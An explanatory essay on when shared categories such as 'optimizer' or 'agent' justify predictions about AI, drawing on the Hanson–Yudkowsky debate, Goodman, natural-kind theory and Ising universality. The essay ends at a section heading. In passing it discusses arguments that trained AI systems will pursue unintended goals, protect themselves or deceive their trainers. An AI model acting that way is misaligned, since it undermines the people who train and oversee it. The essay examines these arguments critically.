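# Arguments from shared abstractions: when "optimizer", "agent" and "selection" support conclusions about AI

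## Analogies and shared categories

People who argue from a shared abstraction put an unfamiliar thing in a general category and conclude that whatever is true of the category is true of the thing. Doctors and insurers do this every day, mostly without trouble. Writers on artificial intelligence do it with much wider categories. They group the training of an AI system with the evolution of species, competition between firms and human planning, call the group "optimization processes" (or "agents", or "evolving populations"), and draw conclusions about machines that nobody has built yet.

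An analogy is looser than a shared category. It is an inference that two things alike in some respects are also alike in another. A shared category is a class defined by a few properties, and anything with those properties belongs to it, even if it differs from the other members in every other way. A whale looks like a fish, but it is a mammal, so a zoologist can predict that it nurses its young.

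### Selection, training and markets

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because heritable variants leave different numbers of descendants. If birds find pale moths more easily than dark ones on dark bark, the next generation will have a larger share of dark moths. Copying errors keep supplying new variants, and the process repeats from whatever survived. Over many generations, this unplanned process produced eyes and wings.

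Gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems. A network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers choose a measure of error, such as how badly the network guesses the next word of a text. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The process can work on a single network, with no population or offspring.

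Sometimes trainers have no correct answer to compare with, so they score what the system does. This score is called the reward, and training changes the parameters so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The reward is a number that the training procedure uses, though the word suggests a treat that the system receives and enjoys.

Markets and firms seem to work in a similar way. In a market, firms that cannot cover their costs close, and rivals copy the ones that can. Inside a firm, managers keep the methods that raise profit and drop the rest.

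Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called both natural selection and human intelligence special cases of optimization, meaning processes that hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging the parts of a car will almost never produce something that travels, yet natural selection and human engineers both reliably produce things about that improbable. In blog posts from 2008, now collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky contrasted these processes with stars. A star that burned longer or brighter passed nothing on to the next star, so every star was a fresh draw from the same distribution. The first molecule that copied itself with occasional errors changed that, because some of the faulty copies replicated better and made more copies, which shifted the search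 toward similar molecules.

The grouping also meets a practical need. Anyone who wants to know what mind-building processes produce has only one finished example to study, the evolution of animals. Putting evolution in a larger class appears to provide much more evidence.

### Two forms of one argument

A writer might argue that trained AI systems will end up pursuing something other than what their trainers measured, and cite evolution as a precedent. Selection for reproduction produced people who use contraception. The writer can use this precedent in two ways.

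| From resemblance | From a shared category |
|---|---|
| Natural selection produced creatures that pursue things other than reproduction. | Optimization processes produce things that pursue goals other than the one the process selected for. |
| AI training resembles natural selection. | AI training is an optimization process. |
| So AI training will probably produce systems that pursue things other than what the trainers measured. | So AI training will produce systems that pursue things other than what the trainers measured. |

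The argument by analogy is always open to the reply that the two things differ. Evolution had no engineers, took billions of years and worked on genes, and the analogy doesn't settle whether any of these differences matters. The argument from a shared category is logically valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if both premises are, so pointing out that a network has no DNA is not an objection to it.

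Putting an argument in a valid form adds no evidence for its conclusion. The conclusion still depends on two premises, a general claim about a category and the claim that the case in question belongs to it. If natural selection is the only optimization process that anyone has examined for a trait, the general claim about optimizers rests on one case. The argument from the shared category then has only as much support as the direct analogy with natural selection, but its weakness is harder to notice because it lies in the general premise.

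The definition of "optimization process" also creates a tradeoff between the two premises. A loose definition clearly includes AI training, but it also includes dog breeding and probably thermostats, so the general premise has to be true of those too. A strict definition makes the general premise easier to defend but makes it harder to show that AI training qualifies. A writer can weaken the general premise to "optimization processes usually do this", but then the conclusion no longer necessarily follows, and the writer needs a reason for thinking that AI training is a typical case.

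The economist Robin Hanson challenged the general premise of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in his review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025). As he paraphrases the book, knowing that selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances, so future AIs will want things we cannot predict and will kill us to get most of them. Hanson replied that our descendants will also change through selection and something like training, so the same reasoning implies that they too will be unpredictable and kill us. Some people objected that AIs would change faster than human descendants, and others that human desires are less pliable. He doubted both claims because culture changes human values quickly and makes people quite pliable. Whether or not the objections are correct, they replace the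 broad class of minds produced by selection or training with a narrower one, "minds that change fast" or "pliable minds", and we would have to examine actual AI systems to tell whether they belong to it.

An argument in Plato's *Phaedo* shows how reasoning from a shared category can fail. Socrates observes that sleep comes from waking and waking from sleep. Life and death are also opposites, he reasons, so the living must come from the dead, and our souls must exist in Hades. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato defends this by placing life and death in "the class of cyclical processes". His opponent, Phaecrinon, replies that giving several very different things one name does not make them random draws from one barrel. He asks why life should not be classed with a candle, which burns down and does not light again the next day. The argument is also circular, because to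 know that life and death form a cycle, one would already have to know that the dead return.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, November 2008

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about whether an AI that improves its own design could very quickly outgrow everything else in the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson thought there was a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded system would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%.

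Hanson and Yudkowsky both reasoned from a category, and Hanson took his from the study of economic growth. He counted perhaps four occasions when a faster mode of growth had appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming ten thousand years ago and industry two hundred years ago. From the statistics of these jumps, he inferred that another might already be due, would take a few years at most, and would leave an economy that doubled every week to month. Yudkowsky read the same history as a history of optimization. He argued that until now the optimizer has stayed almost fixed while its products improved. Genes rarely alter how selection works, and science doesn't change the brain's structure. An AI that rewrites itself would have no such fixed part, so he concluded that earlier growth curves can't be used to predict its progress.

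Yudkowsky had dismissed comparisons like Hanson's as "surface analogies". Hanson's post of November 19, "Abstraction, Not Analogy", rejected the distinction between deep and surface similarities. He wrote that an abstraction ignores some details to bring out others, and that which details to keep depends on the purpose. On this view, an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits the question. To work out the energy a hammer delivers, you need its length, the mass of its head and how much it recoils. To decide whether it would look good on a wall, you need its texture and color. Comparing the hammer to a mask with a similar texture and color is silly if you want to know the cost of carrying it, but useful if you are decorating.

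Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, answered the next day that an abstraction is never neutral, because it groups things together for prediction. Anyone who uses one word, "singularity", for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has already made most of the argument. He therefore thought we should ask where a grouping comes from, and he distinguished two sources. You can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because he is human and the other humans you have seen drink it died. Or you can predict it, even if nobody has ever drunk hemlock before, because you know his biochemistry and know that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junction between his nerves and muscles.

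Yudkowsky also used the hammer example against Hanson, who had written that the cost of carrying a tool depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long would be awkward to carry despite its low volume and mass. Thinking through the causes corrected the category, which is roughly Yudkowsky's argument for putting causes first.

I think the hemlock example is less damaging to Hanson than it looks.

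The biochemist also relies on categories, though narrower ones. Yudkowsky trusts the second prediction because the biochemist has seen many organic molecules and knows how they behave. A commenter, Aron, objected that the contrast was loaded because it set a five-year-old's answer against a college graduate's, and that everything depends on how much you know about the underlying mechanics. In 2008 nobody knew the mechanics of a self-improving AI as well as chemists know those of coniine. Yudkowsky had conceded something close to this in June, when he described his own comparisons as analogies that could support qualitative predictions at best.

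Hanson replied in the comments that his category was not "some arbitrary list of prior events". Yudkowsky's scenario was a sudden speedup in growth, caused by a new feedback channel, in a mostly autonomous system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. Hanson wrote that economists have abstractions for exactly that kind of system, and that thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

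Another commenter, Ian C., said that Yudkowsky's "optimization process" was as broad as Hanson's "singularity". Hanson objected instead that the category was new and untested. He had tried to test it himself in June. He reasoned that if changes to the optimizing process matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. He checked this against five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals. Perhaps two matched the smaller expected jumps, and none matched the largest. Humans, farming and industry had also changed growth rates by similar amounts, whereas he took Yudkowsky's view to imply that the change brought by humans should be much the largest.

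Yudkowsky answered that growth was the wrong thing to measure. A new breed of wolf that burns 10% more energy and hunts 20% better can replace the old breed and leave fewer wolves, because the supply of rabbits is limited. Selection can therefore shrink a population. The biology is sound, but this defense also removes the most accessible evidence that could have counted against him. Hanson said that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to.

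Yudkowsky's better reply, on December 4, applies to tested categories as much as to new ones. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, fits at least three descriptions: growth over time, growth with investment, or growth with the effort of researchers who think at a fixed speed. Past data cannot show which is right, because human researchers did all the work. The descriptions give different predictions once computers do the research, which is the case in dispute. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers left out minds that think faster than humans, and asked how many new assumptions turn a tested abstraction into an untested one. Hanson said he had used one of the simplest standard growth models, and that it was reasonable to add a separate term for the speed of researchers. He gave no general rule for when testing on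 old cases carries over to a new one.

Hanson repeats the complaint in a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, where he calls the lack of such testing his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggests testing abstractions by finding examples and checking which of the abstract claims hold for them or, where one abstraction includes another, by applying both and comparing the results.

### What the category adds

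Hanson's hammer example includes an inference that he and Yudkowsky could both accept. To know that you shouldn't hold a hammer up in a lightning storm, you need to check only that it is long and conducts electricity. As Yudkowsky noted, people drew the boundary of that category before anyone thought about this particular hammer. Its conditions are easy to check, and you would rather not check the conclusion directly. The category is useful because it lets you apply what people learned from other metal objects to a hammer that has never been exposed to lightning.

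Classing life as a cyclical process does not help show that souls return from Hades, because checking whether life belongs in that category is no easier than finding out whether the dead return.

Arguments about AI fall somewhere between the two. It is easy to confirm that engineers train a network by gradient descent, but much harder to confirm that the training has whatever feature made evolution turn out as it did. A researcher who studies a network closely enough to find that feature may already have observed the behavior that the category was supposed to predict. For systems that already exist, testing the behavior directly is often better. Systems that do not exist yet cannot be tested directly, so a category could help us predict their behavior, provided that someone can check its conditions in advance. The usefulness of "optimization", "selection", "agent" and similar categories therefore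 depends on what each adds to direct examination of the new case, and on whether its conditions are any easier to check than its conclusion.

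## When a category supports prediction

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a color word, "grue", to show that the same evidence can fit two categories equally well while the categories give opposite predictions. A thing is grue if it is examined before some future date, say the first day of 2030, and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue.

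An object is grue if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because it was examined before 2030, also grue. These emeralds therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first dug up in 2031 would be green if the first claim is true and blue if the second is.

The puzzle is to explain why nobody expects a blue emerald. Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't explain it, because which word looks simple depends on the vocabulary you start with. He added a second word, "bleen", for things that were examined before 2030 and are blue, or were not examined before then and are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green" as examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen.

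A category is projectible if observed cases are good evidence about unobserved ones. Goodman thought "green" was projectible because people had long used it in successful predictions, while "grue" had no such history. Hanson similarly objected that "optimization process" was a new and untested abstraction. Newness is a sensible reason for caution, but it can't settle whether a category is projectible, since every good scientific category was new once. Oxygen, for example, was a newer idea than phlogiston, the substance chemists had used to explain burning.

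Yudkowsky's rival descriptions of Moore's law raise the same problem as grue. You can't use more data from the years when humans did the research to decide between them. You need a reason to prefer one category beyond its fit with past cases.

### Two minerals called jade

In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the stones people called jade were two different minerals. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminum, and nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, often with some iron. Both are commonly green. Their tightly interlocked grains or fibers make them hard to break, so carvers can cut them into thin, delicate shapes.

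If one piece of jade survives fine carving, you can reasonably expect the next piece to survive it too. But if a laboratory finds sodium in one piece, you can't expect it in the next, which may be nephrite, a different mineral. "Jade" is therefore projectible for toughness but not for chemical composition. Whether "optimizer" or "agent" is a good category also depends on what you want to predict. Either might support a conclusion about how a system will behave while its trainers score it, but not about what it will do afterwards.

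Even the claim that jade is green is less secure than it looks. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, imagines checking the records of millions of green jade samples and finding that all of them were jadeite. "Jade is green" would then combine a well-supported claim about jadeite with an untested claim about nephrite.

Kim gives a general reason for this. Observations that support "all Fs are G" also fit "everything that is either F or H is G", whatever H is. If they supported the wider claim in the same way, they would also support "all Hs are G", and we would have learned about Hs without observing any. Let F be minds produced by natural selection, H be minds produced by gradient descent, and G be the pursuit of goals other than the one the process selected for. Calling both processes "optimization" does not turn evidence about F into evidence about H.

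This doesn't refute the people who group evolution with AI training, because some either-or categories are harmless. Every emerald is either African or not African, and Kim agrees that green African emeralds are evidence about the rest, since emeralds are alike in the ways that matter for color. The person who groups evolution with training has to give a reason for thinking that they are alike as emeralds from two continents are alike, and not merely as the two jades are. (Kim's real target was pain, which might occur in creatures with very different nervous systems, a possibility that philosophers call multiple realizability; *Emergence Unscathed* rejects his conclusion about it.)

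### Why members of a category share properties

Philosophers call a category a natural kind when its members share many properties for a common reason. They disagree about what that reason has to be, so the requirements for a category like "optimizer" to be a natural kind differ between accounts.

Quine (1969) tied projectibility to similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. He admitted that similarity is an obscure notion, because any two things are both members of any number of sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), he thought that evolution had probably given people a rough sense of similarity that suits the world, and that science corrects it. Color strikes us strongly, for instance, but things of the same color may have little else in common. As a science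 matures, it replaces the general notion of similarity with something more specific, as zoologists do when they ask how recently two animals had a common ancestor.

By that standard, the apparent similarity between breeding, training and competition is only a starting point. Yudkowsky's talk of hitting small targets is more specific, but it describes how improbable the results are, and two processes can produce equally improbable results while working in very different ways.

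Richard Boyd's account relies on a mechanism rather than on similarity, which Quine's account used. Boyd uses the term "homeostatic property cluster" for a group of properties that tend to occur together because a mechanism keeps them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of human height. Few people are taller than 2.5 meters, because children inherit their build from their parents and the disorders that cause extreme height often cause early death. No property has to be present in every member, so a dog with three legs is still a dog.

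Boyd's account explains why it is safe to predict that a whale nurses its young. Mammals share a long list of traits because they inherited them from common ancestors. Natural selection and gradient descent have no common ancestor, so anyone who uses "optimizer" to make similar predictions must name some other mechanism that would produce the same further traits in both. For "agent", natural selection is a candidate mechanism, at least among animals. An animal that seeks food usually also avoids injury, partly because animals that did only one of these left fewer descendants. An AI system that pursues a goal will also protect itself only if something in its training or situation links the two.

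Boyd's critics disagree about how much the mechanism matters. Carl Craver doubts that nature alone determines when two mechanisms are of the same kind, or where one ends and another begins. Selection and gradient descent, for example, are the same mechanism if described as "keep whatever scores better", but different mechanisms if described as copying genes and calculating slopes. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, starts from Boyd's account but drops the requirement of a mechanism and asks only whether the properties stay together reliably enough to support inference. That is easier to test on systems that exist, but for systems that don't exist yet, a known mechanism is one of the few reasons to expect an old pattern to continue. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that being a cluster of the kind Boyd describes is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind, so showing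 that "agent" names such a cluster would not settle whether it names a natural kind.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi expects scientists to keep revising their categories until the members share properties that are projectible, meaning they support inferences to new cases, and that help explain other things. He takes a kind to be a property, or a few properties, that cause many others. For example, the number of protons in an atom determines how many electrons a neutral atom has and so how the atom bonds. "Optimizer" fits this account poorly if it means only a process that reliably hits a small target, because hitting the target is a result of how the process works. The category would have to be defined by the feature of the process that causes both its success and the further traits someone wants to predict.

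John Norton, in *A Material Theory of Induction*, goes further and argues that no universal rule determines when we can generalize. Whether an inference is justified depends on facts about its subject. He compares two inferences of the same form. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, because chemical elements are generally uniform in such properties. If a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, we can't conclude that all wax does, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

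The standard example in Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) is Marie Curie's work with radium chloride. From a very small amount, she concluded that all radium chloride would form crystals like those of barium chloride. A few samples were enough because chemists already knew that a crystalline substance generally takes one characteristic form. Norton argues more generally that any pattern of inference would reliably fail in some possible universe. That a pattern works in ours is a contingent fact, and that fact warrants the pattern.

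Under Norton's theory, a practical way to handle a risky inference is to investigate the fact it relies on. Suppose someone concludes that, because a future AI system is the product of optimization, it will pursue goals its trainers did not intend. Norton would ask which fact about that kind of training makes past cases a guide, and "it is optimization" is too vague to be one. His theory still allows broad categories, because a fact can hold over a very wide domain, as the conservation of energy does.

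### Sharing an equation and sharing a cause

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished formal analogies from material ones. A formal analogy holds between two things when the same formal theory describes both, as when one equation appears in two unrelated subjects. A material analogy rests on causal relations that the two things have in common and on similarities that people can observe before they have a theory of the second thing. Her best-known example of a material analogy is sound and light. Echoes resemble reflections, loudness resembles brightness and pitch resembles color, and people could notice all this without a wave theory of light. Hesse thought that predictions about something poorly understood need a material analogy, because you can match up the parts of a formal one only when you already know that the theory applies to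 both things.

A pendulum and an electrical circuit show how far a shared equation goes. Take a weight on a string of length ℓ, and a circuit that consists of a coil and a capacitor, a device that stores charge. Both obey

d²x/dt² = −ω²x

in which x changes over time at an acceleration proportional to −x, so that whatever moves x away from zero, it swings back and overshoots. For the pendulum, x is the angle from the vertical and ω² = g/ℓ, where g is the strength of gravity. For the circuit, x is the charge on the capacitor and ω² = 1/(LC), where L measures how strongly the coil opposes changes in current and C measures how much charge the capacitor holds per volt. The time for one full swing is 2π/ω in both. A one-meter pendulum takes about two seconds, and a circuit with a coil of one henry and a capacitor of one microfarad takes about six thousandths of a second.

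Anything that follows from the shared equation carries over from pendulums to circuits. Quadrupling the string's length doubles the pendulum's period, and quadrupling the capacitance doubles the circuit's. The equation also implies that small and large oscillations take equally long, and that a weak push repeated at the natural frequency builds up a large oscillation. An engineer who had studied only pendulums could predict all of this for circuits.

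Other predictions do not carry over from the pendulum to the circuit. On the Moon the pendulum takes about two and a half times as long to swing, but the circuit's period stays the same, because gravity affects ω only for the pendulum. The equation also has different limits in the two systems. It is accurate for a pendulum only when the swings are small. A pendulum released from 90 degrees takes about 18% longer per swing than the equation implies, whereas an ordinary circuit keeps its period until the charge is large enough to damage the capacitor or the current is large enough to overload an iron core in the coil. The engineer could not have predicted the circuit's limits from the physics of the pendulum.

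Paul Humphreys, in *Extending Ourselves* (2004), called equations that scientists reuse in this way computational templates. He stressed that each template depends on the assumptions used to build it, so anyone who applies it to a new subject has to check that those assumptions hold there, as well as how well the curve fits. Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers, in a 2016 paper on model templates, traced how a model of magnetism was applied to gases and then to social and economic behavior. They argued that scientists transfer both the equation and a general idea of how the system works, in this case that many simple parts influence one another and so produce large-scale order. That idea helps them guess where else the model might apply.

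So finding that evolution and AI training obey the same equation would be informative, and it would justify any conclusion that follows from the equation while its assumptions hold. Forecasting that trained systems will deceive their trainers would require much more, because the equation may describe only how fast the systems' scores improve and not what the systems do.

### The four checks

These cases suggest four checks to make before trusting a prediction from a category.

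Whether something belongs to a category should be decided independently of the conclusion. Socrates's argument about souls doesn't meet this requirement, and arguments about jade can have a milder version of the same problem. If a carver calls a stone jade only when it survives fine carving, the prediction that the next piece of jade will survive is true by definition. The same prediction could be wrong if a gemologist had identified the stone by its density.

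The conclusion should also follow from what defines membership in the category, though not necessarily by logic alone. Boyd would accept a mechanism that keeps the properties together, Khalidi a cause that produces them, and Norton a fact about the subject. Jade and sodium have no such mechanism, cause or fact.

A general claim may predict nothing if it could not have been false. For any behavior, someone can write down a score that the behavior maximizes. "Every agent maximizes some score" is therefore true whatever agents do, so it can't predict what a particular agent will do. Mathematical theorems can't be false either, but they are still useful, because a conclusion drawn from a theorem can be wrong only if the theorem's assumptions don't hold.

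The remaining check is whether the new case meets the conditions of the general claim. The pendulum must swing through a small angle, and the bismuth must be pure and at ordinary pressure.

| Check | Jade: the next piece contains sodium | Bismuth: the next sample melts at 271°C |
|---|---|---|
| Is membership independent of the conclusion? | Yes. Buyers recognize jade by look and feel. | Yes. A bismuth atom has 83 protons, and chemists can identify the element without melting it. |
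| Does the conclusion follow from what defines membership? | No. Two different compositions give the same look and feel. | Yes. The number of protons determines how the atoms bond, and the bonds determine the melting point. |
| Could the general claim have been false? | Yes, and it is false. | Yes. Samples of one element could have melted at many temperatures. |
| Does the new case meet the conditions? | Only if it is jadeite, which takes a separate test. | Yes, if the sample is pure and at ordinary pressure. |

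Chemical elements are among the best categories. There are no atoms between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18, so membership is never a matter of degree, whereas there is no sharp line between the things someone might call optimizers and thermostats. Even so, predictions about an element need carefully stated conditions, such as which form it is in. White phosphorus melts at about 44°C, but red phosphorus does not. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds* reports that some philosophers deny that most elements are natural kinds, especially if membership requires an essential property, but a chemist can predict the melting point of bismuth without settling that dispute.

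### Are categories only a matter of convenience?

Conventionalist philosophers hold that people draw the boundaries between kinds to suit their own purposes, and that scientific divisions have no special standing. Florists call callas and cannas lilies, but botanists place neither in the lily genus. John Dupré, who is not a conventionalist, thinks both groupings are legitimate and that the world can be divided correctly in countless overlapping ways. If that is right, a writer who finds it convenient to class markets and neural networks as optimizers seems to have done nothing wrong.

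The purpose determines which question people ask, as in Hanson's hammer example, but not whether the prediction comes true. If collectors agreed to regard jade as one substance, laboratories would still find sodium in some pieces and calcium in others. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, observes that some categories support successful inference and others do not, and that conventionalists and their opponents both have to explain this. Daniel Dennett's defense of "real patterns" also appeals to success in prediction. Chakravartty's own view is close to the conventionalists', since he argues that kinds do not exist independently of what people think, but he allows that realism may survive about the other things that make talk of kinds objective.

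The four checks therefore don't depend on whether natural kinds exist. Some philosophers want to drop the notion of a natural kind altogether. Conix and Chi (2020), in *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism*, reply that the notion still helps people study what makes a classification non-arbitrary, which is what matters for arguments about AI.

### General intelligence as a property cluster

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Brett Reynolds (2025) applied Boyd's account to general intelligence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed scoring AI systems on ten abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as reasoning, knowledge and long-term memory, with each counting for 10% of the total. Reynolds objected that equal weights count slowness as heavily as an inability to retain anything new, and that a single round of tests doesn't show whether an ability lasts. He suggested that general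 intelligence is a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them together under stress.

He would therefore change the weights and add repeated tests. In his illustrative version, reasoning counts for 14% and processing speed for 6%, mostly because human reasoning scores are more closely related to overall performance on intelligence tests. Evaluators would test a system again after one day, three days and a week, in fresh sessions and without outside tools. They would measure whether its pattern of strengths stays the same (p), how much it retains of what they taught it (d), and whether it corrects its mistakes over several attempts (e), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined score is the geometric mean, (p × d × e)^(1/3), which a single low score reduces more than it would the ordinary average. A system with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets about 0.545, compared with an ordinary average of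 0.67.

A strength of Reynolds's general claim is that it could turn out to be false. He predicts, for example, that among systems with equal reasoning scores at the start, those that retain little will do much worse on new multi-step problems after three days. If they don't, he says, his account of how memory and reasoning are related is wrong. He tested no systems, and he describes his thresholds as illustrative.

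Reynolds's case is weaker on the other checks. He makes stability part of what general intelligence is, so a finding that generally intelligent systems are stable would be true by definition. The weights also come from people, whose abilities go together partly because of how brains develop and what schools teach. AI systems don't develop or learn that way, so something else would have to make their abilities go together. Reynolds writes that many current models score close to zero on long-term memory, yet these models know a great deal and reason well enough to be worth testing. That is some evidence that abilities that go together in people can separate in AI systems. He treats the human weights as provisional and proposes replacing them once researchers have impaired one ability at a time in AI systems and measured the effect on the others.

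## Laws that hold whatever the material

Some categories in physics pass all four checks even though their members are made of different materials. For example, physicists group boiling fluids with certain magnets, and the grouping lets them predict a number to about three decimal places.

If you heat water in a strong sealed container, the liquid expands while the vapor above it gets denser. At 374°C, the critical point, the two have the same density and the boundary between them disappears. Magnets have a critical point too. Iron's magnetization shrinks as the metal heats up and vanishes at about 770°C. Thomas Andrews discovered the critical point of carbon dioxide in the nineteenth century. According to *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* (Pelissetto and Vicari, 2002), Pierre Curie noticed about thirty years later that the transition in iron resembled the one in carbon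 dioxide.

Curie had an analogy. Later physicists found that the resemblance was exact in one respect. Close to the critical temperature Tc,

gap ∝ (1 − T/Tc)^β

where T is the temperature above absolute zero. For a fluid, the gap is the difference in density between liquid and vapor. For a magnet, it is the magnetization. The number β, a critical exponent, determines how abruptly the gap closes. If β is 0.326, getting eight times closer to the critical temperature cuts the gap to about half. If β is 0.5, it cuts the gap to about 35%.

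The match with fluids holds for uniaxial magnets, whose atoms can point only up or down along one line. Atoms in iron have more freedom, and iron's exponent is different. Physicists calculate the shared exponent with the Ising model, a grid in which every site holds an arrow pointing up or down, and neighboring arrows have less energy when they point the same way. The grid also works as a crude model of a fluid if "up" means a molecule occupies the site and "down" means the site is empty.

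Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, calculated two other exponents of the three-dimensional model. The exponent ν = 0.62997097 describes how fast patches of aligned arrows grow near the critical point, and η = 0.036297612 describes how alignment fades with distance at the critical point. These values give a β of about 0.32642 through the relation β = ν(1 + η)/2, which Campostrini, Pelissetto and colleagues (1999) used in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems*. Watanabe, Ito and Hu (2012), in *Phase diagram and universality of the Lennard-Jones gas-liquid system*, instead simulated the motion of individual molecules.

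| System | β |
|---|---|
| Liquid and vapor, three experiments listed by Pelissetto and Vicari | 0.324 ± 0.002, 0.327 ± 0.002, 0.341 ± 0.002 |
| Uniaxial magnets, two experiments from the same list | 0.325 ± 0.002, 0.331 ± 0.006 |
| Simulated fluid, Watanabe and colleagues | 0.3285 ± 0.0007 |
| Three-dimensional Ising model, from the exponents of Chang and colleagues | 0.32642 |
| Mean-field theory | 0.5 |

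The fluid value of 0.341 is too high by several times its stated error, and it is not the only high value. *Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) cites fluid measurements between 0.34 and 0.36, and one of 0.385 for heptane, as reasons to take fluids out of the Ising category. But the power law is exact only in the limit as the temperature approaches Tc. The largest correction grows roughly as the square root of 1 − T/Tc, so at 1% below Tc it is still about a tenth of a constant that differs between fluids. Fits to data taken too far from Tc can therefore give the wrong exponent. For liquid mixtures, *Optical Studies of the coexistence curve of the n-heptane+nitrobenzene mixture* reports that values from the 1970s were typically above the theoretical one, while other experiments supported a range of 0.325 to 0.327. That history favors keeping fluids in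 the Ising category, though experiments are still much less precise than the calculations.

### How the details drop out

Lev Landau gave the first general theory that covered both fluids and magnets. This mean-field theory treats each arrow as if it interacted with the average of all the others. It implied that fluids and magnets share an exponent, but put its value at 0.5. Edward Guggenheim's data on simple fluids and Lars Onsager's exact solution of the two-dimensional Ising model showed that this value was wrong. So physicists correctly grouped fluids and magnets together for decades while believing the wrong value for their shared exponent.

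The right number came from the renormalization group, a procedure for looking at a system on larger and larger scales. Kenneth Wilson developed it from earlier ideas, including Leo Kadanoff's.

We can divide a three-dimensional grid of arrows at some temperature into blocks three arrows wide, each containing 27 arrows, and replace each block with a single arrow that points the way most of the 27 point. The new arrows are three times as far apart, so we shrink the picture to a third of its size to compare it with the original. We then work out how strongly the new arrows would have to interact to produce the same large-scale patterns. The answer usually includes weak interactions between more distant arrows, even if only neighbors interacted at the start, so we have to keep a list of strengths. We then repeat the procedure on the new grid.

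Each round makes patches of aligned arrows three times smaller. At the critical temperature, patches come in every size, with no upper limit, so shrinking them makes no difference, and the list of strengths can settle at values that another round does not change. Physicists call these values a fixed point.

Near the fixed point, each way of departing from it grows or shrinks by a constant factor per round. In the Ising category, only two departures grow. One is the distance from the critical temperature, and the other is anything that favors up over down, such as an external magnetic field. An experimenter can remove both by adjusting the temperature and the field, or the temperature and the pressure for a fluid. All the other departures shrink, including those due to the shape of the crystal or the exact force between two molecules of carbon dioxide. Real fluids lack the Ising model's exact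 symmetry between up and down, but Pelissetto and Vicari explain that this also affects only the corrections.

The power law comes from the growth factors. The results of Chang and colleagues imply that one round multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by about 5.72 and the magnetization by about 1.767. A magnet 5.72 times as far below its critical temperature must therefore have 1.767 times the magnetization, and 5.72 raised to the power 0.326 is 1.767.

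The critical exponents depend on the number of dimensions and on the symmetry of the arrows. In two dimensions the Ising value of β is 0.125, and *Resolution of the Two-Dimensional Ferromagnetic Spin-3/2 Ising Model via Cluster Growth* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.13 to 0.15 for chromium triiodide, a magnet that researchers can make one layer thick. In four or more dimensions the mean-field exponents are right. Fractional dimensions are a mathematical device, and Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues calculated Ising exponents for those between three and four in *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions* (2022). They found very good agreement among several methods. Arrows that can turn within a plane belong to a different category, which includes superfluid helium, and arrows that can turn in any direction belong to another.

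Physicists call these categories universality classes. You can tell whether a material belongs to the three-dimensional Ising class without measuring β, by checking that the sample is thick in all three directions, that one number, such as density or magnetization along a line, describes its state, and that its forces have a short range. The predicted β could also have been wrong, as Landau's was.

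A universality class doesn't determine every property of its members. Carbon dioxide's critical temperature is 31°C and water's is 374°C, and averaging over microscopic details doesn't remove that difference.

Membership in a universality class is also harder to settle for systems out of equilibrium, which the standard theory doesn't cover. Self-propelled particles, a simple model of swimming bacteria, can separate into dense and sparse regions even though they don't attract each other. *Critical Motility-Induced Phase Separation in Three Dimensions is Consistent with Ising Universality* (2025) found exponents close to the Ising value in simulations of such particles, but two earlier studies in two dimensions found a β clearly different from the Ising value of 0.125. Dimension and symmetry alone could not have settled the question. Results can also conflict for a system in equilibrium. An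 experiment on the space shuttle measured the heat capacity of superfluid helium near its transition, and as of 2016 the exponent differed from the best simulations by about eight standard errors. The calculations in *Precision Islands in the Ising and O(N) Models* (2016) favored the simulations.

### Adding up random quantities

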